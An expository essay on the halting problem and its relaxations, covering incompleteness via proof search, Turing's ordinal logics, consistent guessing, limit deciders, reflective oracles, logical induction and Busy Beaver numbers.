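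Suppose S is a sound silent decider. Either answer about its diagonal program would be false, so S gives neither, and the program waits forever. We needed two programs for D to cover both reactions to "undecided", but one is enough for S because nobody can write a reaction to silence. While the program waits, it never has any sign that S will not answer at the next step.

An outsider is in a similar position. With D, anyone can confirm that `looper` runs forever by repeating a finite computation. No such computation exists for S, since observation alone can't confirm that a program runs forever. An outsider must know that S is sound to conclude that S will never answer and that its diagonal program will therefore run forever. If S has a bug, it may still answer "runs forever", and the diagonal program will then stop.

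### Gödel's theorems from a decider that searches for proofs

Whether a decider is sound can be a deep question in its own right. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that are explicit enough for a program to check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A theory T is consistent if it does not prove any statement together with its negation. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, uses such a theory to build a silent decider. Given a program p, the decider does two things at once:

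1. It simulates p, and answers "halts" if p stops.
2. It goes through all texts in order, and answers "runs forever" if it finds a proof in T that p runs forever.

Every "halts" answer is correct because p did stop. A "runs forever" answer is correct if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Such a theory can verify any finite computation step by step, so if p halts, T proves that it halts. If T also proved that p runs forever, T would be inconsistent.

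So if T is consistent, this decider is sound, and since the halting problem is unsolvable, there must be some program it fails to answer about. That program doesn't halt, because if it did, the simulation would have shown it. T also doesn't prove that the program runs forever, because the search would have found the proof. So "this program runs forever" is a true statement that T can't prove. This is the core of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931.

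We can also exhibit such a program. In the decider's diagonal program, the simulation is useless, since it only simulates a program that is waiting for the simulation. Without it, what remains is short:

```
G:
    for each text t, in order of length:
        if t is a proof in T that G runs forever then stop
```

Suppose T proves that G runs forever. Then G finds that proof and stops. T can verify this finite run, so it also proves that G halts, which makes T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists and G runs forever. Gödel's original sentence amounts to "I am not provable". Avigad describes the program version as the statement that the algorithm searching for a proof of that same statement doesn't halt.

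By the theorem, T also can't refute the statement, but this part needs an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* discusses an example that shows why, the theory formed by adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the new theory, because otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency. Yet the new theory proves that a program searching Peano arithmetic for a contradiction will eventually stop, when in fact the program runs forever. The theory proves only that the program stops at some time, and never proves a false claim about when. Avigad's decider avoids this kind of error because it establishes halting by simulation and uses the theory only for proofs that a program runs forever.

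Gödel excluded such theories by assuming ω-consistency, which means that T never proves that some number has a property while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Since G runs forever, T can verify for each n that G hasn't stopped after n steps, so an ω-consistent T doesn't prove that G halts. J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption. In terms of programs, his improvement corresponds to keeping both branches of the diagonal program:

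```
R:
    for each text t, in order of length:
        if t is a proof in T that R halts then loop
        if t is a proof in T that R runs forever then stop
```

If T proved either statement about R, R would find the first such proof and do the opposite of what it proves. R's run up to the `loop` or `stop` instruction is finite, so T could also prove the opposite statement. A consistent T therefore proves neither.

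The outsider who says that G runs forever has reasoned that it does so if T is consistent. T can formalize this reasoning, provided it has slightly more arithmetic than it needs to verify single computations. So T proves "if T is consistent, then G runs forever". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G runs forever, which no consistent T does. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So a consistent T can't prove the premise that the outsider needs, namely that the decider built on T is sound.

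A three-answer decider built on the same theory has no such gap. It searches all proofs up to some fixed length and returns "undecided" if none settles the question. If T is consistent, the decider returns "undecided" about its own `looper`, and T can prove that `looper` runs forever by following the decider's finite run. That proof must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the decider would have found it and `looper` would have stopped.

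People who accept that G runs forever do so because they believe T's axioms, and a proof of T's consistency inside T would have been poor evidence anyway. As Aaronson points out to a reader, a theory with 0 = 1 among its axioms proves everything, including its own consistency.

### Turing's ordinal logics

If T can't prove its own consistency, one can add the statement as an axiom. The new theory proves that G runs forever, and then has its own version of G, just as D2 had its own `stopper`. Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, the doctoral work that he published in 1939, asked how far one gets by repeating the step. Write F(0) for the starting theory and let each theory add an axiom that the one before it is consistent:

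- F(1) is F(0) plus "F(0) is consistent", F(2) is F(1) plus "F(1) is consistent", and so on
- F(ω) has the axioms of all these theories together
- F(ω+1) is F(ω) plus "F(ω) is consistent"

The labels are ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, ω+1 comes after ω, and there is no last ordinal. Turing used the term "ordinal logic" for a uniform method of attaching a theory to each ordinal. The steps he mainly used were a little stronger than statements of consistency, but consistency statements are simpler and still illustrate the method.

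He wanted to know whether every true statement of a certain kind is proved at some stage. Every true statement that a program runs forever is proved by stage ω+1. This seems to offer a way around Gödel's theorem, and almost a decider, because if a program M runs forever, we could search the stages until we find a proof that it does.

The weakness is in the definition of F(ω). It has infinitely many axioms, so in practice we specify it by a program that prints them, and many programs print the same list. Aaronson explains the proof with the following one, where M is the program in question and F(0) has finitely many axioms:

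```
P:
    print the axioms of F(0)
    for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        if M halts within t steps
            then print "the theory printed by P is consistent"
        else print "F(t) is consistent"
```

If M runs forever, P prints exactly the axioms of F(ω). If M halts, P prints an axiom stating that P's own theory is consistent, which makes that theory inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. So if P's theory is consistent, M runs forever, and even a modest theory can prove this implication. At stage ω+1 we add the axiom that P's theory is consistent, so the theory at that stage proves that M runs forever.

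The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* observes that the long tower of consistency statements is unnecessary here, because an odd description of the starting theory would serve just as well. We could describe the theory's axioms as "the axioms of F(0), and also 0 = 1 if M ever halts". If M runs forever, these are the same axioms as those of F(0). But the statement that the theory so described is consistent already implies that M runs forever, so the information about M comes from the description.

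A decider based on this method would be useless, because P can be written for any program M, including one that halts. If M halts, P's theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that M runs forever. The decider would answer "runs forever" for every program. To avoid this, it would have to accept only descriptions that really define a stage of the tower. But P defines one exactly when M runs forever, so checking P would mean answering the original question. Welch notes in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* that, in general, telling which descriptions of ordinals are genuine is harder than the questions we hoped to settle. Even a halting oracle, an imagined device that answers every halting question correctly, would not be enough.

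Turing saw this, and wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". One could use it to prove Fermat's last theorem, if that is true, but only by assuming its truth when choosing the ordinal. He had hoped to use large ordinals with simple descriptions, but the theorem uses small ones with artificial descriptions. He had also hoped that ordinal logics would separate ingenuity from intuition in mathematics. Ingenuity, the skilful arrangement of steps, could be left to a machine with enough time, and intuition would be needed only to judge that a formula represents an ordinal. The theorem does confine intuition to that judgement, but in the cases where the theorem helps, making the judgement requires solving the original problem.

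Turing wanted to measure the depth of a theorem by the ordinal needed to prove it. This requires that two descriptions of the same ordinal lead to the same theorems, and he showed that an ordinal logic with this property can't be complete. Two descriptions of ω+1 can give theories with different theorems, and if M runs forever, a description of ω+1 made for M gives a theory that proves it.

### Feferman's theorem

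Turing was mainly interested in a larger class of statements, those of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture has this form, and so does the statement that a given machine is circle-free. He could not show that his ordinal logics prove every true statement in this class.

Theories built by repeatedly adding local reflection do not prove every truth about circle-free machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof. Each step adds, for every statement A, the axiom "if the previous theory proves A, then A". If the previous theory does prove A, the new axiom adds nothing. If it does not, a search for a proof of A runs forever, and the new axiom follows from that fact. So whatever these theories prove already follows from the starting theory and the true statements that particular programs run forever. A program with a halting oracle could list everything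 that follows from these. If the list included every truth about circle-free machines, the program could decide which machines are circle-free, but a halting oracle is not enough to decide that.

*Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (Feferman, 1962) showed that a step called uniform reflection is strong enough. For each property, this step adds the axiom "if the previous theory proves of each individual number that it has the property, then every number has it". When the progression starts from Peano arithmetic, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage before the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Feferman's proof is difficult. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025) gives two new proofs and sharp bounds on the number of stages needed.

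Feferman's result is much stronger than Turing's, but it helps no more in building a decider. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that his proof also relies on artificial descriptions of axioms, and that we know these describe a natural theory only if we already know that the target statement is true. His descriptions are far more complicated than Turing's P, but circular in the same way.

A natural remedy would be to fix one description for each ordinal in advance, so that nobody could tailor it to the statement at hand. Feferman and Clifford Spector studied such selections in 1962. Some selections miss even true statements that a program runs forever. In a mailing-list message titled *Consistency of formal systems*, Torkel Franzén therefore called it "a bit misleading" to say without qualification that repeated reflection yields all the truths of arithmetic. Other selections do yield all these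 truths, but Welch adds that finding one is no easier than recognising genuine descriptions.

Turing had given the general reason before he proved any completeness theorem. If a program could recognise the genuine descriptions of ordinals, it could go through all descriptions, keep the genuine ones and pool the theorems of their theories. The result would be a single theory whose theorems a program could list, so by Gödel's theorem it would miss some truths. An ordinal logic can therefore be complete only because no program can tell which descriptions are genuine.

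## Deciders that guess, revise or answer at random

Answering "undecided" protects a decider from its diagonal program. Other ways to relax the demand for a correct verdict on every program are to let the decider guess when nothing would ever expose a wrong guess, change its verdict later, answer at random, or give a probability. The diagonal construction still defeats every program that guesses, but not revisable verdicts, random answers or probabilities. However, no program can compute the random answers to a known precision.

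### Guessing about programs that never stop

Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* defines the consistent guessing problem. A guesser receives the text of a program that outputs "yes" or "no" if it halts. If the program halts, the guesser must report its output. If the program runs forever, the guesser may answer either "yes" or "no", but it must answer.

This looks easier than the halting problem because a guesser never has to recognise that a program runs forever. A guesser with a halting oracle could ask whether the program halts, run it if it does, and otherwise say "yes". Without an oracle, running the program fails for the same reasons as it does for the halting problem, with or without a time limit.

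The diagonal construction rules out every other method too. Suppose `guess` is a program that solves the problem, and consider:

```
contrary:
    answer = guess(own text)
    if answer = "yes" then output "no"
    else output "yes"
```

Since `guess` always finishes, so does `contrary`, and it outputs the opposite of the guess. `guess` may give any answer for a program that runs forever, but `contrary` halts, so the guess about it had to be right. A three-answer decider can avoid this error by answering "undecided", which `guess` can't do.

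Unlike the diagonal program for halting, `contrary` contains no loop, so the argument also works in a language whose programs all halt, if they can call one another and invert an answer. In such a language a guesser is an interpreter, so the language can't contain an interpreter for itself.

Aaronson introduced the problem to derive Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem, which assumes only consistency. If a consistent theory proved or refuted every statement, we could guess a program's output by searching for a proof or a refutation of "this program outputs yes". The search would always end. If the program halts, the theory can prove what it outputs, so the search gives the right answer because the theory is consistent. If the program runs forever, the theory might prove something false about it, but any answer is acceptable in that case. A reader pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook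 has basically the same proof.

### Why guessing is still easier than halting

No program solves either problem, but some imagined devices that solve the guessing problem would be enough to solve the halting problem. Suppose we knew that such a guesser answers "yes" for every program that runs forever. To test whether a program p halts, we could give it the program "run p, then output no". It would answer "no" if p halts and "yes" if p doesn't. It is harder to determine whether one method works with every guesser, whatever it answers for programs that run forever.

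No method does, and the first step in proving this is to show that if a machine M halts with every guesser it might consult, an ordinary program can confirm this. The program simulates M, and each time M asks about a new program, it splits the simulation into two branches, one for each answer. Meanwhile it runs the programs that M has asked about, and drops a branch if one of them halts with a different output from the answer that branch assumed. Once every remaining branch has halted, the program has confirmed that M halts with every guesser.

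If M halts with every guesser, this process eventually finishes. If it never finished, there would be arbitrarily long branches that have not halted and that no simulation will ever rule out. Each split produces only two branches, so by König's lemma, some branch would continue forever. Its answers would agree with the output of every program that halts, so some guesser would give exactly those answers, and M would run forever with that guesser.

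No single method can turn every guesser into a halting oracle. Suppose one could. Take any machine N that uses a halting oracle, and replace the oracle with this method and a guesser. The new machine halts with every guesser if N halts, and with none if N doesn't, so an ordinary program could confirm that N halts. A halting oracle can tell whether that ordinary program will ever succeed, so a machine with a halting oracle could decide halting for all machines with a halting oracle. That is impossible, because such a machine has its own diagonal program, which consults the same oracle and does the opposite of the machine's answer.

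Aaronson raised the question in the comments under *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, where Andy Drucker answered it with a different proof. Drucker's first proof built a guesser a few answers at a time, so that each machine in turn would fail to solve the halting problem with the guesser's help. He then noticed a gap. For some machines, no finite set of answers leads to a mistake, but an infinite series of answers makes the machine run forever. His second proof uses a 1972 theorem of Jockusch and Soare to show the stronger result that, for any yes-or-no problem no program can decide, there is a guesser that doesn't help to decide it. Before Drucker found the gap, Aaronson had called consistent guessing by far the most natural problem he had seen strictly between the computable problems and the halting problem.

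### Changing the verdict later

A decider can also display a provisional verdict and correct it when necessary. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam both published work on procedures of this kind in 1965. For halting, the procedure is short:

```
revise(p):
    for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if p halts within t steps then show "halts"
        else show "runs forever"
```

If p runs forever, the verdict is right from the start and never changes. If p halts, the verdict changes at most once, when the simulation reaches the step where p stops. A program that always settles on the right verdict in this way is a limit decider.

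`revise` currently shows "runs forever" for the 25-state Goldbach machine, and we can't tell from the display whether this verdict is final. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares such procedures to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be good if the algorithm has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

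A diagonal program can't defeat `revise`, because it never receives a final verdict to act on. If it waits for one, it waits forever, and "runs forever" is correct. If it acts on the verdict shown at t = 1000, it reads "runs forever" and stops, like the diagonal program of the million-step decider, and `revise` later changes its verdict to "halts".

But no program can compute, for each p, a time after which the verdict is final. If one could, reading the verdict at that time would give a total and sound two-answer decider, which cannot exist.

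The diagonal construction works again if we ask about programs that revise their own output. Suppose L is a limit decider for the question of whether a program's display eventually settles on "yes". Then consider:

```
waverer:
    for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        show the opposite of L's verdict on own text at stage t
```

L must settle on some verdict about `waverer`, but the display of `waverer` settles on the opposite verdict. L is wrong, so no such limit decider exists.

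With a halting oracle, we can decide any question that a limit decider can. For each stage t in turn, we use the oracle to check whether the verdict will ever change after t. We stop at the first t after which it won't, and return the verdict at that stage. A halting oracle isn't enough to decide Turing's circle-free problem, so a limit decider can't decide it either.

### An oracle that may answer at random

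Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, study machines that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A query to O consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult O as well, so the correct answer can depend on how O answers. For machines that are certain to output 0 or 1, O is reflective if it follows these rules:

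- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer 0 or 1 at random, with any odds.

Each call gets a fresh random answer, so the odds for each query describe the oracle completely.

The diagonal program for this oracle is the machine M that outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2). M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that O returns 1 for this query. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

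- If x is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. O must then always answer 1, so x would be 1.
- If x is greater than 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. O must then always answer 0, so x would be 0.
- If x is exactly 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and O is allowed to answer at random.

Only x = 1/2 is consistent. M outputs the opposite of O's answer on every run, but the query was about M's probability of outputting 1, and when that probability is exactly 1/2, neither answer is wrong.

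Other diagonal machines lead to other odds. If M outputs 1 − O(M, 0.9), O answers 1 with probability 0.1 and M outputs 1 with probability 0.9. If M calls O(M, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 0, then (1 − x)² must equal 1/2, where x is the probability that O answers 1, so x is about 0.293. A machine could also call the oracle 1,001 times and output the opposite of the majority answer. This gives it a good estimate of x, but its probability of outputting 1 still changes smoothly with x, and x = 1/2 is still consistent.

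Fallenstein and colleagues also give a version for machines that might run forever. O must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer. For an ordinary program M without coin flips or oracle calls, O(M, 1/2) therefore returns M's output if M halts, and either answer if it doesn't. This extends consistent guessing to machines that can query O.

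### Why such an oracle exists

Machines can query the oracle about each other in circles, so it isn't obvious that one set of odds can satisfy the rules for all of them at once. For the single machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2), we can draw a graph with an assumed value of x on the horizontal axis and the values that the rules then allow on the vertical axis. The only allowed value is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. Every value from 0 to 1 is allowed when x is exactly 1/2, so the graph has a vertical segment there. A value of x is consistent if the graph meets the diagonal line, where the two values are equal, and this happens on the vertical segment at x = 1/2. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at 1/2, only the end points of the segment would remain, and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

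The general proof does the same for all queries together. An oracle corresponds to an infinite table with a number between 0 and 1 for every query. Fallenstein and colleagues add a column for each machine's probability of outputting 1. Given any table, the rules determine which tables may follow it, called its permitted successors here. A reflective oracle is a table that may follow itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a table exists if three conditions hold. Every table must have at least one permitted successor, and any mixture of two permitted successors of a table must be permitted too. Finally, if a sequence of tables converges and a sequence of their permitted successors converges, the limit of the successors must be a permitted successor of the limit of the tables. The condition on mixtures holds because the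 oracle may use any odds at an exact tie.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the table, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for some finite sets of queries. The machines in these queries may call the oracle only with queries from the same set, and at most B times each. The method translates n such queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, who each have two options. Any Nash equilibrium of the game, a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone, gives suitable odds for the oracle. For one query about a machine that makes one call, the game has three players.

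For all queries at once, Leike and colleagues replaced the fixed-point theorem's bare guarantee with a search that finds a reflective oracle in the limit:

1. Put all queries in a list.
2. At stage k, take a table of odds for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2^k.
3. Run the machines in these queries for k steps, using the table for the oracle's answers, and discard the table if the results already contradict it.
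4. If the table passes, extend it by one query and make the odds more precise. If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounded versions of it pass every test, so the search never runs out of tables. There are only finitely many tables of each size, so the search goes back to each stage only finitely often. The odds for each query therefore converge. As with `revise`, we never know whether the search will later change an early entry.

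No program can do better by computing the odds to a known precision. If a program could compute them to within a third, rounding its results to 0 or 1 would solve the consistent guessing problem, and `contrary` shows that no program can solve that problem.

Leike and colleagues also prove that a reflective oracle isn't always enough to decide halting. Suppose some machine could decide halting using any reflective oracle, including the one that the search finds. With correct halting answers, we could work out when the search has nearly settled on the odds for a query, and so compute those odds to within a third. We could then write a machine that computes the oracle's odds on a query about itself and does the opposite of the likelier answer. This machine's output involves no chance, so the oracle must give a definite answer about it, and that answer is wrong. Reflective oracles avoid this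 contradiction only because machines built to do the opposite of their answers can't compute their odds in this way.

### Players who predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues designed reflective oracles for games in which each player tries to predict the other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's source code, they can't both predict correctly, because the loser would have switched if it had. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ends. With a reflective oracle, each player can query the oracle about which option is better. The only consistent answers are random, and each player chooses heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

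In repeated games, players must also learn how the others behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who reply optimally to their beliefs come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies, because the best reply to the class often lies outside it. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed time, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if we add the strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

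Leike and colleagues proposed the class of all strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. It contains every computable strategy and also the optimal replies to beliefs about the class. In an unknown game, a player who wrongly believes that some action leads to permanent loss may never try it and so never discover the mistake. For such games, Leike and colleagues therefore use players that pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act on it for a while. These players approach an equilibrium.

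In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns a known repeated game. They supply the missing proof. Two of the 2016 paper's three authors also worked on this one. The 2025 paper also extends reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs. For each machine, the oracle then has one cut-off per output, and the cut-offs must add up to 1. If the machine sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs.

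Several theorems from economics seem to rule out such a class. Wyeth and colleagues explain that John Nachbar's results assume that, for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the random one would make with at least some fixed probability. Their class violates this assumption by diagonalisation, because it contains a strategy that, on move t, queries the oracle about the t-th machine and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some machine on the list, so it differs from this strategy on at least one move.

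A different objection, from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that rational players choose at random only if their options are exactly equal in value, and small random changes to the rewards would almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also adjust the values until they are exactly equal, through the way it treats machines that run forever. This answers the mathematical objection, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle.

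The paper also acknowledges that all players must use the same reflective oracle, and that this is hard to justify. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts its own actions. Wyeth and colleagues apply their results to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its own future behaviour rather than planning it. Earlier work on this agent assumed that its actual strategy was among those it considered possible, but did not construct a class for which this is true. The class based on reflective oracles has this property.

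### Prices instead of verdicts

A program can also give a probability that another program halts, instead of a verdict. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and updates these probabilities in stages, called days. The paper treats the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slower process outputs theorems one after another.

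A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that takes only a reasonable amount of computation each day. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that a program can compute such prices.

If a simple procedure lists one program for each day and all of them halt, the price of "today's program halts" approaches $1, even if the programs take far too long to run. If instead the underlying theory can prove that every program on the list runs forever, the price approaches $0.

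If a program runs forever but the theory can't prove it, as with Gödel's program G, the price of "this program halts" does not approach 0. But the price of "this program halts within today's time limit" does, for any computable limit, however quickly it grows from day to day. Garrabrant and colleagues say this puts such programs in a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some programs that do halt after a very long time.

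A diagonal program can read these prices, because they are computable. For each day n, consider:

```
spoiler(n):
    if the price of "spoiler(n) halts" on day n is below 0.5 then stop
    else loop
```

The sentence "`spoiler(n)` halts" is true exactly when the price of a share in it on day n is below 50 cents. At 30 cents the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, while at 70 cents it is false and a share is worth nothing. No price matches the share's value, but the price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

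To see why, suppose the price were below 48 cents on infinitely many days. Consider a trader that buys nothing at 49 cents or above, up to one share at 48 cents or below, and a proportionate fraction in between, never holding more than one unpaid share. Every share it buys costs less than 49 cents and eventually pays $1, because the sentence is true whenever the price is that low. The trader never risks more than 49 cents, and its profits grow without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price is below 48 cents on only finitely many days.

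Similarly, if the price exceeded 52 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that turn out to be worthless. The argument works for any positive margin, not just 2 cents, so the price must approach 50 cents. For any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price approaches p.

One circularity remains, because the algorithm must set each day's prices while allowing for how traders will react to them. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of every trade to vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. In effect, traders see prices only to a limited precision. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that finding prices for all sentences together relies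 on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also requires continuity. The algorithm needs only an approximate solution, so a program can compute each day's prices in finite time, unlike the odds of a reflective oracle.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares such sentences to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a day he does not expect. The sentence about `spoiler(n)` is similar because it is true when its market price is low. It still has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by computing the price for day n. On later days the market can use this result, and the price of that sentence moves to $0 or $1.

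A price near 50 cents is therefore a reasonable response to `spoiler(n)`, but it isn't a verdict. If we read a day-n price of 50 cents or more as "halts" and anything less as "runs forever", we would be wrong about `spoiler(n)` every time. The guarantees also cover only what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor and the algorithm is too inefficient for practical use.

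### What each relaxation gives up

| Relaxation | Can a program do it? | What happens with the diagonal program | What the relaxation gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing about programs that run forever | No | It halts with the opposite output, so the guess is wrong | Information about whether a program halts |
| Revising the verdict | Yes | It can act only on a provisional verdict, which the decider later corrects | Any general way to know when the verdict is final |
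| Answering at random | Only in the limit | The oracle's odds settle where neither answer is false | A definite answer at exact ties, and odds that a program can compute to a known precision |
| Giving a price | Yes | The price approaches the threshold that the program uses | A verdict, and a useful bound on when prices become accurate |

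## How many programs a three-answer decider can settle

Every sound three-answer decider leaves infinitely many programs undecided, but these may still be a tiny share of all programs. The smallest possible share depends on the kind of program and on how we count programs. A group of volunteers has settled all Turing machines with up to five states and two symbols, so no estimate is needed for those.

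### Almost every machine, in one model

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) describes a fast decider that settles almost every Turing machine of one common type. The tape has a left end, where the head starts, and every square initially holds a 0. Each machine has n states, a separate halt state and a table of 2n lines. Each line gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, so there are 4(n + 1) ways to fill it. A head that moves left from the first square falls off the tape, which ends the computation, but Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count this as halting.

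The decider simulates an n-state machine until it halts, its head falls off the tape or it repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. If a state repeats, the decider answers "undecided". Otherwise it reports whether the machine halted. As n grows, the share of n-state machines that the decider settles approaches 100%.

This works because the head moves at random at first. When a machine enters a state for the first time, half of the possible table lines for that state move the head left and half move it right. Half of all machines therefore fall off the edge of the tape on their first step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind is certain to reach the edge eventually, and a machine with enough states will probably reach it before repeating a state.

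The undecided share becomes small only for machines with a great many states. A rough calculation from the random walk gives a share of about 0.82 divided by the fourth root of n, where n is the number of states. That is 10% for machines with 4,600 states and 1% for machines with around 46 million.

The settled machines are also uninteresting because nearly all of them fall off the tape, and the share that halts approaches zero. If we counted falling off as halting, that share would approach 100%.

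### What happens when the count changes

The proof fails for a tape endless in both directions, because the head has no edge to fall off. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015), Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen reported that the question was still open for such tapes. Hamkins and Miasnikov have a weaker result that holds for every type of Turing machine. A machine whose table never mentions the halt state can't halt, and a decider can check this by reading the table. The share of n-state machines like this is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

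For ordinary programming languages, the share of programs a three-answer decider can settle can depend on how we count texts with syntax errors. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that far more C++ texts contain syntax errors than compile. If we count a faulty text as a program that does nothing, almost every program is trivial, and the interesting ones together have a share of zero.

We can make the halting problem easy in this sense by choosing how to number the programs. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of whole numbers almost decidable if a program can settle membership for every number in some decidable collection whose share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches 100% as N grows. Suppose we give the nth program the number 2^n and let every other number stand for a program that stops at once. A decider can then answer "halts" for every number that isn't a power of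 2 and "undecided" for the rest, which settles almost every number without examining any of the original programs.

Some limits are harder to avoid. Rybalov's *On the strongly generic undecidability of the halting problem* (2007), which Valmari cites, concerns deciders whose undecided share shrinks exponentially as n grows. A counting argument shows that no sound three-answer decider can do this:

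1. Take any machine M with k states. For larger n, consider the n-state machines whose first k states have exactly M's lines. The other states make no difference, because M never enters them, so all these machines behave like M.
2. They agree on 2k lines with 4(n + 1) options each, so they make up 1/(4(n + 1))^(2k) of all n-state machines. Since k is fixed, this share shrinks only like a power of n.
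3. If the undecided share shrank exponentially, it would eventually be smaller than this, and the decider would have to settle at least one copy of M.
4. We could then find out whether M halts by trying copies of increasing size until the decider settled one. This would work for every M, which is impossible.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the tape has an end. It is also consistent with Hamkins and Miasnikov's decider, since the share of programs it leaves undecided shrinks only like a power of n.

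Bienvenu and colleagues look for results that don't depend on the details of one programming language. They use optimal languages, in which programs are strings of bits and the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other given language. That number doesn't depend on the output. An optimal language may waste a fixed share of its texts on syntax errors or padding, even 99% of them, but the useful share can't shrink towards zero as the texts get longer.

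In an optimal language, the undecided share can't approach zero. Let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all programs of up to n bits side by side until H of them have halted, then write down a string that none of them produced, which therefore has no program of up to n bits. So H can't have a description much shorter than n bits, because that description could be turned into a program of up to n bits for the string.

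A good decider would supply such a description. It answers "halts" for at most H programs, and the shortfall is no more than the number of undecided programs, so we only need to record the shortfall to recover H. Each time the undecided share halves, this record becomes one bit shorter, so a share that approached zero would eventually make the description too short. For each decider, the undecided share therefore stays above some positive constant, though we can't tell from this argument how large the constant is. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that the share of programs that halt has no limit in an optimal language, so no single figure gives the percentage of programs that halt there.

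### Busy Beaver numbers

We can avoid these problems by trying to settle every program on a finite list. In 1962 Tibor Radó proposed a contest that requires this. Its machines have n states, two symbols and a tape that starts blank and is endless in both directions. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting.

Anyone who knows S(n) can decide halting for all n-state machines that start on a blank tape. If a machine is still running after S(n) steps, it will never halt, because S(n) is the longest that any of these machines runs before halting. So no program computes S(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, since an upper bound would work just as well as a time limit.

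Each S(n) is nevertheless a definite number, and people may be able to prove its value, though the difficulty varies with n. Running the 25-state Goldbach machine for S(25) steps would settle Goldbach's conjecture, so proving the value of S(25) is at least as hard as settling the conjecture.

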